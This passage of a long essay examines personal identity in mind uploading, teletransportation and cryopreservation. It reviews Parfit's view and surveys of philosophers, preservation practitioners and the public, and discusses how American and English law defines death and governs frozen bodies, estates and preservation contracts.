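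The dilemma is a stronger objection to the idea that death is a tragedy worth almost any sacrifice to avoid. Parfit hoped his view would weaken the fear of distant death. Someone who fully accepted it could regard uploading as about as good as staying alive, but be less desperate to do either.

### "Did she die?"

Suppose that technicians slice a woman's brain and run an accurate, conscious emulation of it. Her husband asks whether she died, though he already knows that her brain is gone and that someone with her memories and character is asking to speak to him. On Parfit's view, there is nothing else for him to find out, and he is asking only which description to use.

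deRosset (2023), in a set of course notes, raises the objection that this changes the subject. Asked who the original person is after a division, Parfit says that the question isn't important. A philosopher may be able to leave it there, but a court has to decide who owns the house and whether the husband is free to remarry.

Parfit allows that the law may need to settle whether a person still exists. It could count a person as the same one as long as surgeons replace less than half of their body, much as someone might count a repaired audio system as the same one if the new parts cost less than half its original price. He calls such answers "mere decisions". An arbitrary line cannot make one case as good as survival and the next as bad as death, so the law would still have to justify the legal consequences on each side. Where the law doesn't need a yes or no, graded rules would fit Parfit's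 view better.

Some of Parfit's moral conclusions are more contentious. He thought his view should lead people to give less moral weight to the separateness of persons, the fact that each has a life of their own. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, disputes this step from self-concern to moral theory. A legislator could therefore agree with Parfit about what to hope for from a brain scan and still want strict laws about killing.

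Parfit separates the moral question from the legal one. He thinks doctors should stop the heart of an irreversibly unconscious patient who asked for this in a living will, even though the patient is still alive in the ordinary sense. But lawmakers, he says, may have to consider how often doctors would make mistakes, or whether relatives might put pressure on patients. Similar considerations would apply to the woman and her emulation. A legislature might classify destructive scanning as death because scans often fail, or as survival because the upload would otherwise wake with no money and no home.

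## What philosophers, practitioners and the public believe

Researchers have asked philosophers, preservation practitioners and members of the public about teletransporters, uploads and frozen bodies. Some questions are about whether a person would survive, some about whether the procedure is morally acceptable, and some about whether respondents would choose it for themselves. One person's answers to these questions need not agree. Gäb, for instance, says nobody knows whether an upload would be him, but still thinks a dying person should probably upload. Someone else might be sure of surviving and refuse for religious reasons.

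### Philosophers

Chalmers and the philosopher David Bourget surveyed professional philosophers about the teletransporter in 2009 and 2020. In 2009, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% thought the traveller dies. In 2020, the figures were 35.2% for survival and 40.1% for death, as quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025). Another 10.1% were undecided, and 7.5% thought there was no fact of the matter, which is close to Parfit's view that the question can be empty.

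Survival therefore went from seven points ahead of death in 2009 to five points behind. The share choosing survival hardly fell, and most of the increase for death matched a drop in the share giving neither answer. Philosophers may have changed their minds, or different philosophers may have replied.

Chalmers reports that the 2009 answers varied with people's theories of personal identity. Among philosophers who held a psychological view, 67% said the traveller survives and 22% said the traveller dies. Among those who held a biological view, the figures were 12% and 70%. Believers in a further fact, such as a soul, were more evenly divided, at 33% and 47%.

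A philosopher's theory is therefore a good but imperfect guide to the answer. The 22% may accept something like Parfit's Narrow criterion, which requires psychological continuity to have its normal cause. The 12% are harder to explain, since nothing of the traveller's body reaches Mars.

These figures probably overstate how many philosophers think they would survive as an upload. The replica on Mars has an ordinary brain, so a philosopher can say that the traveller survives and still believe that a computer could never be conscious.

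### People committed to preservation

Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues surveyed practitioners of biostasis, their term for preserving people in the hope of reviving them. They invited 46 people from among their own professional contacts and the speakers at a biostasis conference. Of the 22 who replied, most were researchers, and 59% had been involved in the field for ten years or more.

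The main question was what respondents thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming somebody did it as well as possible. Thirteen mostly or fully expected it to be revival and to allow their experience to continue, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected it not to be revival. Overall, 73% at least leaned towards calling emulation revival and 23% at least leaned against.

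Each of the 22 respondents accounts for 4.5 percentage points. Even if they had been a random sample from a much larger field, the true figure could plausibly be between about 52% and 87%. But they had chosen both to work on preservation and to answer, and several of the study's authors work for companies or charities that preserve people. Respondents who had no interest in preservation for themselves could answer as they imagined an acquaintance who had signed up would, so some answers may not express the respondent's own belief.

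Cryonicists in general seem less convinced. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half agreed that their own emulation would be them "in the ways that matter". If respondents answered in those terms, the figure is hard to interpret, because a follower of Parfit could agree while thinking the emulation would be a different person. On Parfit's view, identity is not one of the things that matter.

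On average, the practitioners gave emulation a 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive somebody preserved in 2025 or earlier. They gave 53% to molecular nanotechnology (machines that could repair or rebuild tissue atom by atom) and 23% to a more conventional kind of cell repair. Fourteen of the 22 expected emulation to become available first. People who think an emulation would only be a copy might therefore have to wait for a method that arrives later, if at all.

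Nanotechnology might not satisfy them either. In one version that McKenzie and colleagues describe, machines would take the preserved brain apart layer by layer, record the positions of its atoms or molecules, and build a new body to the same pattern. This would work like Parfit's teletransporter, but with a long delay. In another, the machines would store the original atoms and later return them to their old positions. Weber might still have to call the result a replica, as he did with the restored statue.

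McKenzie and colleagues also asked what evidence would make respondents more than 95% confident that a brain still held the information critical for identity and most long-term memories. Of the 21 who answered, 17 accepted images in which researchers could trace the connections between neurons. Four said no indirect measure would convince them.

One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation would keep the opinions of the person it came from. An emulated enthusiast would stay enthusiastic, and an emulated sceptic would probably be distressed to learn what had happened. This complicates Chalmers's prediction that reports from uploaded friends will persuade most people that uploading is survival. The first volunteers would mostly be enthusiasts, so their emulations would give favourable reports whether or not the original people had survived.

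### Does the person go with the mind or the body?

Most people have never had to decide what they think about personal identity, so psychologists usually give them a story and ask what happened to the person in it. In 1970 the philosopher Bernard Williams described two such stories that seem to support opposite theories. In one, a person's mind moves to a new body, and readers tend to think the person goes with it. In the other, somebody wipes a person's mind and then hurts the body, and readers tend to think the person will feel the pain. The first reaction suggests people survive only if their psychology does, and the second suggests they can survive without it.

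Experiments partly confirmed Williams's prediction. In 2010 Nichols and Bruno asked people whether a patient survives a brain transplant, using a scale from 0 to 9. The average answer was 5.95 when the patient's psychology was preserved and 4.09 when it was not. Both numbers are close to the midpoint of 4.5, so people were either unsure or divided. In Williams's second story, people tended to say that the patient would feel the pain even after losing all their memories. Williams had suspected that people judged the two stories differently because he told one about "you" and the other about somebody else, but Nichols and Bruno found the same pattern when they told both in the same way.

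Latham and colleagues, in *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, tested both stories more fully and got a different result. In the first story, surgeons move your brain, with its memories and character, into an exact copy of your body and destroy the old body. In the second, doctors wipe your brain to prevent an infection and then give you a series of painful injections. The researchers varied whether each procedure succeeded and whether the story mentioned pain, which made eight versions. Most people said they survived, whichever version they read.

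Most respondents thought the patient had survived even when the transplant failed and a scan of the brain found none of the patient's memories, beliefs or personality traits. Fewer thought so than when the transplant succeeded.

Latham and colleagues then told some participants that no stream of consciousness connected the patient's mental states before the procedure with any that came after it. On a strict stream-of-consciousness theory, the patient could not survive this. Most participants still thought the patient would survive, and the extra information made no detectable difference. The researchers also considered whether people believed in survival because they trusted doctors not to recommend an operation that would kill the patient. To test this, they replaced the doctors with scientists who had no interest in whether the patient survived, and again the answers did not change.

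Another variation gave the person who woke up a separate name, to help participants imagine that someone new had come into existence. When asked directly whether they were that person, 62.5% of 392 participants said yes.

Latham and colleagues suggest that people may have a minimal idea of survival, perhaps believing in something like a featureless soul that could continue without memories or any particular body. Or people may use several ideas at once: a minimal one for judging whether someone survives, a richer one for moral responsibility, and a third for keeping track of each other in daily life.

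Part of the result has a simpler explanation. In the failed transplant, the surgeons still move the patient's brain, so anyone who thinks a person is a brain should say the patient survives. That reason would not apply to destructive uploading, which would leave no brain.

Participants could also answer only yes or no, so somebody who barely leaned towards yes counted the same as somebody who was certain. Nichols and Bruno's averages suggest that many people may be close to the middle. In the versions that mentioned pain, the researchers asked "will you feel the pain?" instead of asking about survival, and counted a yes as belief in survival. Wiley's complaint about the word "you" applies here, since the question makes it easy to assume that the patient is still there to feel something.

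Latham and colleagues excluded more than half of their participants (784 of 1,517 in the first experiment and 1,202 of 2,311 in the second), mostly for wrong answers to questions about the story. Some exclusions were necessary to remove bots and careless respondents, and the researchers see no reason to think that the remaining people were unusual. But one of the questions was about what the procedure would do to the patient's memories and personality, and people who found it hard to imagine losing all of these might have been more likely to get it wrong. After the exclusions, a majority of the remaining participants could be as little as a quarter of the original sample.

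### One person in two places

Many arguments about copies assume that one person cannot be in two places at once. Parfit thought that if two bodies could live at opposite ends of the earth, it would be "intolerable to deny that they were different people". In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested whether other people agree.

They gave 100 Americans a story about a man called Derek, who has a teletransporter at home. In one version he wants to visit his wife on Venus, and a figure steps out of the machine in her apartment. In the other he wants to visit both his wife and his mother, who is on Mars, and a figure steps out in each place. In both versions, Derek's house on Earth is left empty.

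Of the people who read about one journey, 86% said that Derek hugged his wife. They were much more willing than the philosophers to treat the machine as a means of travel. Of those who read about two journeys, 70% said that Derek hugged both women.

The second group seemed less sure when Weaver and Turri asked the question in other ways. When they could tick as many places as they liked to show where Derek was, only 56% ticked both Venus and Mars. They gave the statement that both women were hugging "the same person who was just on Earth" an average rating of 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 6, not far above the midpoint of 3.5.

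Readers familiar with *Star Trek* might just have been going along with the story, so Weaver and Turri ran a second experiment about surgery, similar to Parfit's divided-brain case. Doctors grow two new bodies from Derek's DNA and put half of his brain in each. This time 73% said that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother. Weaver and Turri report that, in later experiments, people still said that one Derek was in two places for at least a week, even when the two bodies had changed very differently.

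The stories somewhat encourage readers to see both patients as Derek. In the surgical version, his wife greets one as her dear husband and his mother greets the other as her dear son. Weaver and Turri ran another experiment to test whether their finding depended on such social cues, and they report consistent results across all their experiments. But readers may also be using a loose, everyday notion of sameness. Few people have firm views about the identity of icebergs, yet psychologists have got similar answers about an iceberg that splits in two and about animals that a machine duplicates.

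These answers fit Wiley's view that BioDave and DigiDave both continue Dave, but the story leaves out the hardest case for that view. Both Dereks have just arrived somewhere, and nobody remains on Earth who could say that the machine failed. Readers who accept two Dereks might answer differently if a third man were still in the booth, particularly if someone were about to kill him.

### Choosing between two successors

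In *Putting your money where your self is*, Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) asked 1,525 American participants to favour one successor over another. The participants imagined that an accident during space travel would split them into two people. These successors would divide five things between them: the original's body and appearance, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions. Whatever a successor did not inherit would come from a random stranger of the same age and gender. Each participant read about one of the 32 possible divisions.

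In the first study, 704 participants divided $100,000 of insurance money between their successors. An equal split was the most common choice. Participants who favoured one successor tended to choose the one with their memories or their personality, while the body, friends and possessions had no significant effect. When one successor had the memories and the other had the personality, more than half of participants divided the money roughly equally.

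How people share money is an imperfect guide to whom they identify with. Some participants said they wanted to be fair to both successors, and 87 used the money to make up for what a successor had lost. In the second study, Woike and colleagues therefore told 821 new participants they had inherited an estate that nobody could divide or sell, and asked which successor should have it.

The original's memories now mattered most, multiplying a successor's odds of being chosen by about 9.5. Having the original's personality multiplied the odds by 3.7, the body by 1.6 and friends by 1.5, while possessions made no significant difference. On these figures, a successor with only the memories would have a roughly even chance against a rival with everything else. A successor with both the memories and the personality would be chosen more than three times in four.

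This gives only limited support to the idea that a person survives as an upload, with their memories and personality but not their body, because the other candidate in that comparison has a stranger's mind. After a nondestructive scan, BioDave would have Dave's memories and personality as well as his body. If both candidates have the same mind, even a weak preference for the original body might lead people to choose BioDave.

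On average, participants in the first study agreed that they had survived the accident but tended to reject the statement that they were the same person as before. They may have been drawing Parfit's distinction between identity and what matters in survival, or they may have taken "the same person" to mean "unchanged", which nobody in these stories was. The first reading is less likely because people gave almost the same ratings when Woike and colleagues asked how important each of the five things was for identity and for survival. Some participants identified with both successors, as Weaver and Turri's readers did with the two Dereks, and others identified with neither.

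Woike's participants cared a great deal about memory, while Latham's thought they could survive without any. The difference may come from the task. People readily say they are the person who wakes up when there is only one, but when two wake up and only one can inherit, they have to choose, and they most often use memory to do so. Nozick's closest-continuer theory also allows a rival to affect who survives, but it requires the winner to be close enough to the original. Latham's participants seem to have set that standard very low.

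### Approving of uploading

People can approve or disapprove of uploading without having a view on whether the person survives it, and the stories used in approval studies often include the answer. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), 1,007 participants read about a scientist who injects himself with microscopic robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one, copy the brain's functions to a computer and shut down. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated nine statements, such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way", from 1 to 7.

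Average approval was 4.58 among people who believed that the conscious personality ends at death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among believers in some kind of afterlife. All three averages are near the middle of the scale. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also tended to approve less, but the correlation was only −0.19, explaining less than 4% of the variation in approval. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory because they had not planned them when they registered the study.

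It is unclear why believers approved less. They might fear that the computer would leave the soul behind, or think it wrong to escape death even if the method works. The results also provide little evidence about copies, because the researchers chose a story in which the body dies so that participants would not picture two versions of the same mind.

An earlier study by Laakasuo and colleagues, quoted on the LessWrong page *study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, offers indirect evidence of what people believe about survival. People who were more anxious about death approved of uploading more, and so did people who condemned suicide more strongly. The researchers had expected neither result. They concluded that readers did not see the scientist in the story, who loses his body when he uploads his mind, as dying or killing himself. This inference is reasonable, since people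 who condemn suicide are unlikely to approve of an act they consider suicide, but asking the readers directly would have provided better evidence.

Brewer and Cuddy used a more representative sample in *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* In February 2024 they surveyed 1,015 American adults, with quotas for gender, age, race, education, income and region. They asked how strongly people supported or opposed developing technology to upload human minds to a computer. The average answer was slightly opposed, at 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 4. Making other planets habitable was more popular, at 2.28. Respondents nevertheless thought it slightly more likely than not that people would develop uploading.

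Men, younger people, and people who watch science fiction or follow science news were more favourable to uploading. The importance of religion in respondents' lives did not predict their support once Brewer and Cuddy controlled for other factors. This is a little surprising given the results on afterlife beliefs, but the two studies measured different things. Many people who believe in an afterlife are not especially religious, and someone might accept a scientist's right to experiment on himself without wanting anyone to develop the technology for general use.

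### Wanting it

In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) asked people whether they would upload themselves. They built a website that uses video clips to tell the stories of two fictional uploads. Nathan, from the television comedy *Upload*, lives as an avatar in a virtual world after a fatal car accident. Simon, from the game *Soma*, has his brain scanned in 2015 and wakes up in 2104, so his case is rather like restoration from a very old backup. The 128 participants spent an average of 71 minutes on the site.

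Of the participants, 38% said they would upload if their bodies were dying, and a sizeable share were unsure. Only 28% would accept existing as a copy, and most worried that the upload would not truly be them. In the game, Simon regards his new existence as a direct continuation of his old self. Only a minority of participants said they would see it that way, but most thought the life would still be worth living.

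Thornton and colleagues conclude that people have become more favourable to uploading since 2020, when just over a quarter of 82 respondents to an earlier survey said they would do it, but the evidence for a trend is weak. The two surveys questioned different people, and the later group had watched video clips about uploading, with no control group to measure the clips' effect. With samples this small, the difference of about 11 points could also be due to chance.

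The participants' reasons make it even harder to infer what they believed about identity. When they ranked 13 possible benefits of uploading, "being there for loved ones after death" came first with 165 points, ahead of greater happiness and well-being with 98. A dying mother might want her children to have an upload of her even if she expected to be dead. Among the possible harms, participants worried most about mental abuse or torture, which would be terrible for the upload whether or not it was the original person. Being "just a copy or clone" tied for third place with hacking and loss of privacy.

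People can already buy preservation, but not an upload, so researchers can compare what people say about preservation with what they do. Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021), in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation*, recruited nearly 1,500 Americans through the classified-advertising site Craigslist. The researchers belong to a foundation that promotes preservation. Their advertisement offered a chance to win a $100 gift card and mentioned "brain freezing", which may have attracted people already interested in the subject. The respondents were also younger and poorer than Americans in general.

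Almost half (48%) agreed that cryopreservation was an exciting idea and that they intended to look into it, 39% were interested in talking to a company about signing up, and 6% said they intended to be preserved when they died. Of that 6%, 81% had taken no step to formalise the decision, such as making a will or telling their family.

If 6% of all Americans really had this intention, there would be nearly 21 million of them. Gillett and colleagues put the number of living people who have made arrangements at about 3,100, or one for every 6,800 people with the supposed intention. Survey answers about wanting preservation commit respondents to nothing and are a very poor guide to what people will do. The same is probably true of the answers from the 38% who told Thornton and colleagues that they would upload.

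Doubts about the science do not fully explain the gap, since 44% thought there was a good chance that cryopreservation would work. When Gillett and colleagues asked why people had not signed up, 49% said they had never thought about it and 39% said it was too expensive. The most common worry, which 45% chose, was that their loved ones would not be with them when they woke. Fear of death was not significantly associated with interest in preservation, but in the study by Laakasuo and colleagues it was associated with greater approval of uploading.

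None of these answers shows whether respondents expected to be the person who woke. The survey's introduction said that future scientists might use a well-preserved brain to "read memories or restore consciousness", and a customer would presumably care which of the two happened.

Only 4% of respondents agreed that cryopreservation should be illegal, while 59% disagreed and 36% were unsure. Some respondents overestimated the opposition, with 14% thinking that most people would support a ban.

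## How the law decides that a death is final

English and American law allow people to have themselves frozen, but only once they are dead. Mullock and Romanis (2023) point out in *Cryopreservation and current legal problems* that starting earlier might be homicide. A doctor must therefore declare a death final before preservation can legally begin, even though preservation is done in the hope that the death can be reversed. Doctors have some discretion in making that declaration because lawmakers have never settled how final a death has to be.

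### Irreversible or permanent

American states base their definitions of death on the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model statute from 1980. Under the Act, a person is dead if either their circulation and breathing or all functions of their entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped. Doctors must apply accepted medical standards, which the Act does not spell out. The brain test became necessary because a ventilator can keep blood and air moving through someone who will never wake or breathe unaided.

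Doctors in hospitals often declare death before the loss of heartbeat is strictly irreversible. Suppose a man has refused resuscitation, his heart stops, and a doctor declares him dead a few minutes later. A team with a defibrillator might still have restarted his heart, so the stoppage was not irreversible. The neurologist James Bernat calls such a stoppage permanent, because the heart will not restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. Parent and Turi (2020), in *Death's Troubled Relationship With the Law*, observe that doctors already work to Bernat's standard, although the statute requires irreversibility.

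Parent and Turi would change the statute to match the practice. They think that doctors give patients a reason for distrust when they silently ignore the statute's wording, and that obeying it would mean treating bodies with no prospect of recovery. But Parent and Turi accept permanence only where doctors withhold treatment because it would restore nothing meaningful, and only if doctors apply the same criteria to everyone.

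Under a permanence standard, whether someone is dead depends on what other people plan to do. Two men could be in exactly the same state, but one would be dead because his doctors have stopped treatment and the other alive because an ambulance crew is about to start it. Critics have made a similar objection to Nozick's closest-continuer theory. Parent and Turi also mention a worry that the reasoning is circular, since the patient is dead because treatment won't help, and treatment won't help because the patient is dead.

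A method of recovering organs has given the dispute practical consequences. Minutes after doctors declare a donor dead by the circulatory test, surgeons attach a pump that sends blood through the organs again. In NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross argues that these donors are "no longer dead", since the circulatory test depends on nobody trying to restore circulation. Surgeons clamp the vessels to the head to keep blood out of the brain, but the transplant surgeon Claire Morgan told NPR that she and her colleagues had seen signs of life when blood got through. Under the first national policy on the procedure, which takes effect on 6 December 2026, surgeons are also to cut holes in the vessels so that any blood that passes the clamp drains away.

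Cryonics teams also restart the circulation. Mullock and Romanis describe volunteers who ventilate a newly dead person so that the heart pumps blood, while they give drugs and begin cooling. If Ross is right about organ donors, it is doubtful whether the person is dead while their blood is moving.

### The stalled revision

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the American states, set up a committee to revise the Act. According to *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022), one of the main questions was whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". Another was whether a person can be dead while the brain still controls the release of some hormones. The usual bedside tests for brain death do not check for this, although the Act requires all brain functions to have ceased.

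One proposal would have defined brain death as permanent coma and permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* called this "a travesty of law and common sense", arguing that a person in a coma is alive.

The committee stopped work in the autumn of 2023. Its leaders told participants that they would schedule no further meetings, according to an email quoted by Heartland Daily News. In Scientific American's *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer*, the neurologist Ariane Lewis attributes the pause to fear that states would not adopt a revision when people disagree so deeply about death. *The Enigma of Brain Death* attributes it to a disagreement within the committee about the basis for brain death. The drafters of the original Act believed that the brain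 coordinates the body's functions, so the body soon dies without it. The new committee learned that a body can stay biologically alive for years after a diagnosis of brain death, and its members could not agree on what to conclude from this.

The 1980 wording therefore still stands. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists new projects on deed fraud and the ownership of pets after divorce, but none on death. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to organ donation safety*, which the governor signed in April 2026, keeps the phrase "irreversible cessation" but adds a safeguard. If anyone present, including the patient's spouse, reports a possible sign of life during organ recovery, the team must stop and reassess the patient.

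States also differ over brain death. In New Jersey, doctors must keep treating a patient until the heart stops if the patient's known religious beliefs reject brain death, while California and New York require only "reasonable accommodation" of a family's objections. A patient with a beating heart and no brain function could therefore be legally dead in one state but not in another.

The change of wording has gone more smoothly in Britain. English courts follow the medical profession's definition of death, so doctors can revise it without waiting for Parliament. The 2008 code that Mullock and Romanis quote required irreversible loss of the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. In January 2025 the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges replaced it with an updated code, whose neurological test the law firm Weightmans summarises as the *permanent* loss of brainstem function.

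### Why a frozen person is dead

Both "irreversible" and "permanent" give odd results for someone preserved in liquid nitrogen. If "irreversible" means that nobody could ever restart the lost functions, then whether a woman died in 2026 may depend on what engineers can do in 2150. If "permanent" means that nobody will try to restart them, then a woman whose relatives have paid a company to try might not be dead.

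Courts avoid both results because doctors judge by present medicine. Mullock and Romanis apply the British tests to a frozen person, who would not respond to any stimulus or breathe unaided. They accept that someone might argue there is a small theoretical chance of future recovery, but they see no evidence that anyone in this condition could be recovered, and conclude that the person is dead. American doctors would reach the same conclusion under the Act's "accepted medical standards".

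Cryonics organisations call the people they preserve patients, and Alcor describes its work as "an extension of critical care medicine". Yet their business depends on those patients being legally dead. Alcor charges about $200,000 to preserve a whole body and $80,000 for a head, and members often pay through life insurance. If a court ruled that a frozen member was still alive, the insurer would not owe the death benefit.

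### Who controls the body

A dead person can't own anything or enforce a contract, and in England a body is not property that anyone can leave in a will. Funeral instructions are not binding. The executor decides what happens to the body. If there is no will, the decision falls to the next of kin, starting with the spouse and then the children. A court can settle who has the right to decide, but will not normally choose between burial, cremation and freezing.

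In the English case of JS, a 14-year-old girl with a rare terminal cancer wanted to be frozen and told the court she hoped somebody might wake her "in hundreds of years' time". Her mother supported her, but her estranged father at first objected. In 2016 Mr Justice Peter Jackson gave the mother the sole right to decide what happened to her daughter's body and barred the father from interfering. JS died that October, and according to Michigan Public's *14 year old girl wins court case to freeze dead body* (2016), her body went to the Cryonics Institute in Michigan.

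BioEdge reports that the judge insisted he was not approving of cryonics or ordering anyone to freeze JS. He had decided a family dispute about what would happen to JS's body after death, and didn't need to consider whether JS might live again. He called for regulation, partly because of events at the hospital, where staff described the volunteers who prepared the body as under-equipped and disorganised. Staff also said the hospital had been pressured to allow procedures it had not agreed to.

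Danielle Baker, 31, had signed up with the company Oregon Cryonics to have her brain preserved, but no relative supported her wish. She had also signed a Document of Gift, the form Americans use to donate organs. In December 2018 she was found dead in the woods near her father's house in Kentucky. Istvan's *We need better laws to protect the rights of future frozen cryonicists* describes how a volunteer drove overnight from Cincinnati to show Baker's papers at the morgue. Her family wanted a cremation, and it took place three days later. Istvan, who campaigns for life extension, thinks the outcome was unjust but accepts that nobody broke the law. A friend of Baker's has proposed a "Danielle's Law" that would require states to honour such documents.

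Courts do sometimes enforce the Document of Gift. Iowa State University Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Court Upholds Head-Freezing Contract* describes an Iowa appeal over a man whose siblings had buried him instead of having his head frozen. The siblings argued that the case was pointless because the company itself admitted that the procedure would no longer work after he had been buried for so long. The court upheld the agreement because the man had clearly wanted to be preserved and Iowa courts give weight to the wishes of the dead, even though the ruling was by then very unlikely to help him.

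### Money and broken promises

Inheritance law treats frozen people like anyone else who has died, so their property goes to their heirs. *To Die in Order to Live*, a post on the pro-cryonics blog Fight Aging!, warns readers not to expect to keep any wealth, because everyone left in charge of it will have reasons to use it for something else. A trust might help, since trustees can hold money for people who do not exist yet, such as unborn grandchildren. But a trust for a revived person might have to last for centuries, during which that person could not check on the trustees. Moritz College of Law (2024) says that cryonics is only beginning to affect this area of law.

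Relatives may also lose money if the preservation goes ahead. JS's father worried that he would have to pay for hers. Mullock and Romanis suggest that rich people could give their relatives a financial reason to support the preservation by making an inheritance conditional on it.

It is also unclear what a company owes if it fails to preserve someone as agreed. Laurence Pilegram, who died in California in 2015, had paid Alcor to preserve his whole body "no matter how damaged". Alcor kept the head and had the rest cremated, and his son sued. Mullock and Romanis think the most likely remedy in England would be a refund or a reduced price. Courts award damages for a loss, and a dead person is usually thought to lose nothing by not being frozen. The estate that would bring the claim also normally ceases to exist once the heirs receive their shares, so it is hard to see who would sue if a tank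 failed in 2090.

Mullock and Romanis suggest that a creative court might award damages for the loss of a chance. In an old English case, *Chaplin v Hicks*, an actress learned too late that she was a finalist in a beauty contest and missed a 12-in-50 chance of a prize. The Court of Appeal held that she could recover damages although nobody knew whether she would have won. A court that applied this to a botched preservation would have to accept that a legally dead person had a chance of living again, and decide how much money that chance was worth.

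### Waiting for the heart to stop

Brains begin to deteriorate within minutes of losing their blood supply. Alcor advises starting preservation within one or two minutes of the heart stopping, and preferably no later than 15, so it keeps a team on standby for about a week before an expected death. McKenzie and colleagues say the best preservation would start before legal death, as it does with laboratory animals, so the conditions practitioners call "ideal" are only the best the law allows.

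Thomas Donaldson tried to change this. Doctors told him in 1988 that he had an incurable brain tumour. He feared that it would destroy much of what he wanted to preserve before it killed him. In 1990 he asked a California court to declare that he had a constitutional right to "premortem cryogenic suspension" and to other people's help with it. The court described him as a man who "wishes to die in order to live". It acknowledged his unfortunate position but held that the state's interest in preserving life outweighed his claim.

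Donaldson saw the freezing as an attempt to save his life, but the court could see it only as ending his life, since no one had ever been revived from it. He lived until 2006, when Alcor preserved him. If he had won, he might have given up some fifteen years of ordinary life for an uncertain chance of more. However, any damage the tumour did in those years was beyond repair by the time Alcor's team could start preserving him. California has since legalised assisted dying, but only for patients whom doctors expect to die within six months, so that law would probably not have helped him in 1990.

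In an October 2025 survey of 334 US physicians about preservation, 44.3% supported starting the procedure before the heart stopped in patients who had chosen both preservation and assisted dying, while 28.8% opposed it. Because blood clots can block the preserving chemicals, the survey also asked about anti-clotting drugs, and 70.7% would let doctors prescribe them to dying patients who want preservation. Allowing the drugs would require a much smaller legal change, since doctors already prescribe them to living patients, whereas replacing a patient's blood with preservative would itself cause death.

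### Other places to draw the line

In 1992, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, a long-serving director of Alcor, proposed a different test, which he called information-theoretic death. Under this test, people are dead only when the information in their brains needed to revive them can't possibly be recovered. McKenzie and colleagues compare it to the ancient script Linear A, which scholars can't decipher because too little of it survives.

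Merkle's test, unlike current law, explains why it could matter whether Baker's family cremated her or froze her. Under Kentucky law she was already dead when she was cremated, but on Merkle's view the cremation may have killed her, if her brain had not already decayed too far.

But a doctor at a bedside couldn't apply the test, because nobody knows how much damage future technology could undo. Loss of information also comes in degrees. One practitioner in the survey by McKenzie and colleagues counted as death only the destruction of at least half of a mind, and said that "death is not all or nothing". The test would also make almost everyone who dies in hospital legally alive for hours or days afterwards. Surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead, so they would have to wait, and few organs would still be usable. The test also assumes that recovering the information would recover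 the person. Weber would deny this if the recovery meant slicing the brain for a scan.

The bioethicist James Hughes has asked whether frozen people should count as living, dead or missing. If they counted as living, their spouses could not remarry, their heirs could not inherit, and a technician who let a tank run dry might be guilty of manslaughter. If they counted as dead, relatives with the right to the body could have them thawed and cremated. One of the baseball player Ted Williams's daughters tried to do this after her half-siblings sent him to Alcor.

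Classifying a frozen person as "missing" is an attractive compromise because the law already deals with people who might come back. Courts often presume that somebody is dead after about seven years without news, which lets the family move on, and they have rules for the rare person who reappears. A missing person may well be alive, but each year without news makes that less likely. A frozen person's whereabouts are known, and the passing of time is little evidence of whether they will wake, since nobody expects a revival in the first seven years. A legislature could still borrow the rules on reappearance without the presumption of death. It could let the estate pass at once, forbid anyone to destroy the brain without a good reason, and decide in advance what a revived person could claim.

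Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist who defends preservation in his 2024 book *The Future Loves You*, is more concerned with access to preservation than with labels. He thinks brain preservation is likely enough to work that health systems should offer it to anyone who wants it, as they do other end-of-life care. His proposal would help people like JS, who needed rich or generous relatives and a co-operative hospital, and it would replace volunteers with trained staff. A public service would also reduce the danger, raised by Mullock and Romanis, that companies exploit the dying, but it would give official backing to a procedure that may not work. The strength of the case depends on how likely preservation is to keep what matters.

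### What the experts think survives

The 334 physicians gave a median estimate of a 25.5% chance that preservation under ideal conditions could keep enough information in the brain for future revival. More found such a revival implausible (47.0%) than plausible (27.9%). Most were not brain specialists, and 150 worked in primary care. Those who knew more about preservation tended to give higher estimates, either because knowledge makes people more optimistic or because optimists read more about the subject.

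Zeleznikow-Johnston led a survey of 312 neuroscientists, published in 2025. About 70% agreed that long-term memories are stored mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. Their median estimate was about a 40% chance that anyone could ever extract a long-term memory from a static record of a brain's structure, and about the same chance that a preserved brain could be turned into a working emulation. They disagreed on which structural details a record would have to include.

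Practitioners are more hopeful, as one would expect of people who have chosen the field. On average, the 22 who answered McKenzie and colleagues gave a 38% chance that current methods would fail to keep the necessary information even if carried out perfectly, which leaves a 62% chance of success. The physicians gave 25.5% in answer to a similar question, though one figure is a mean and the other a median.

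All three surveys have authors with a stake in preservation. The practitioner survey's 14 authors include people from Alcor, Nectome and the European Biostasis Foundation, and Jordan Sparks, who ran Oregon Cryonics when Baker died. Preservation researchers also wrote the questions for the physicians and helped Zeleznikow-Johnston write those for the neuroscientists. The authors' stake matters less in the surveys of physicians and neuroscientists, because most respondents had no connection with preservation, though people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

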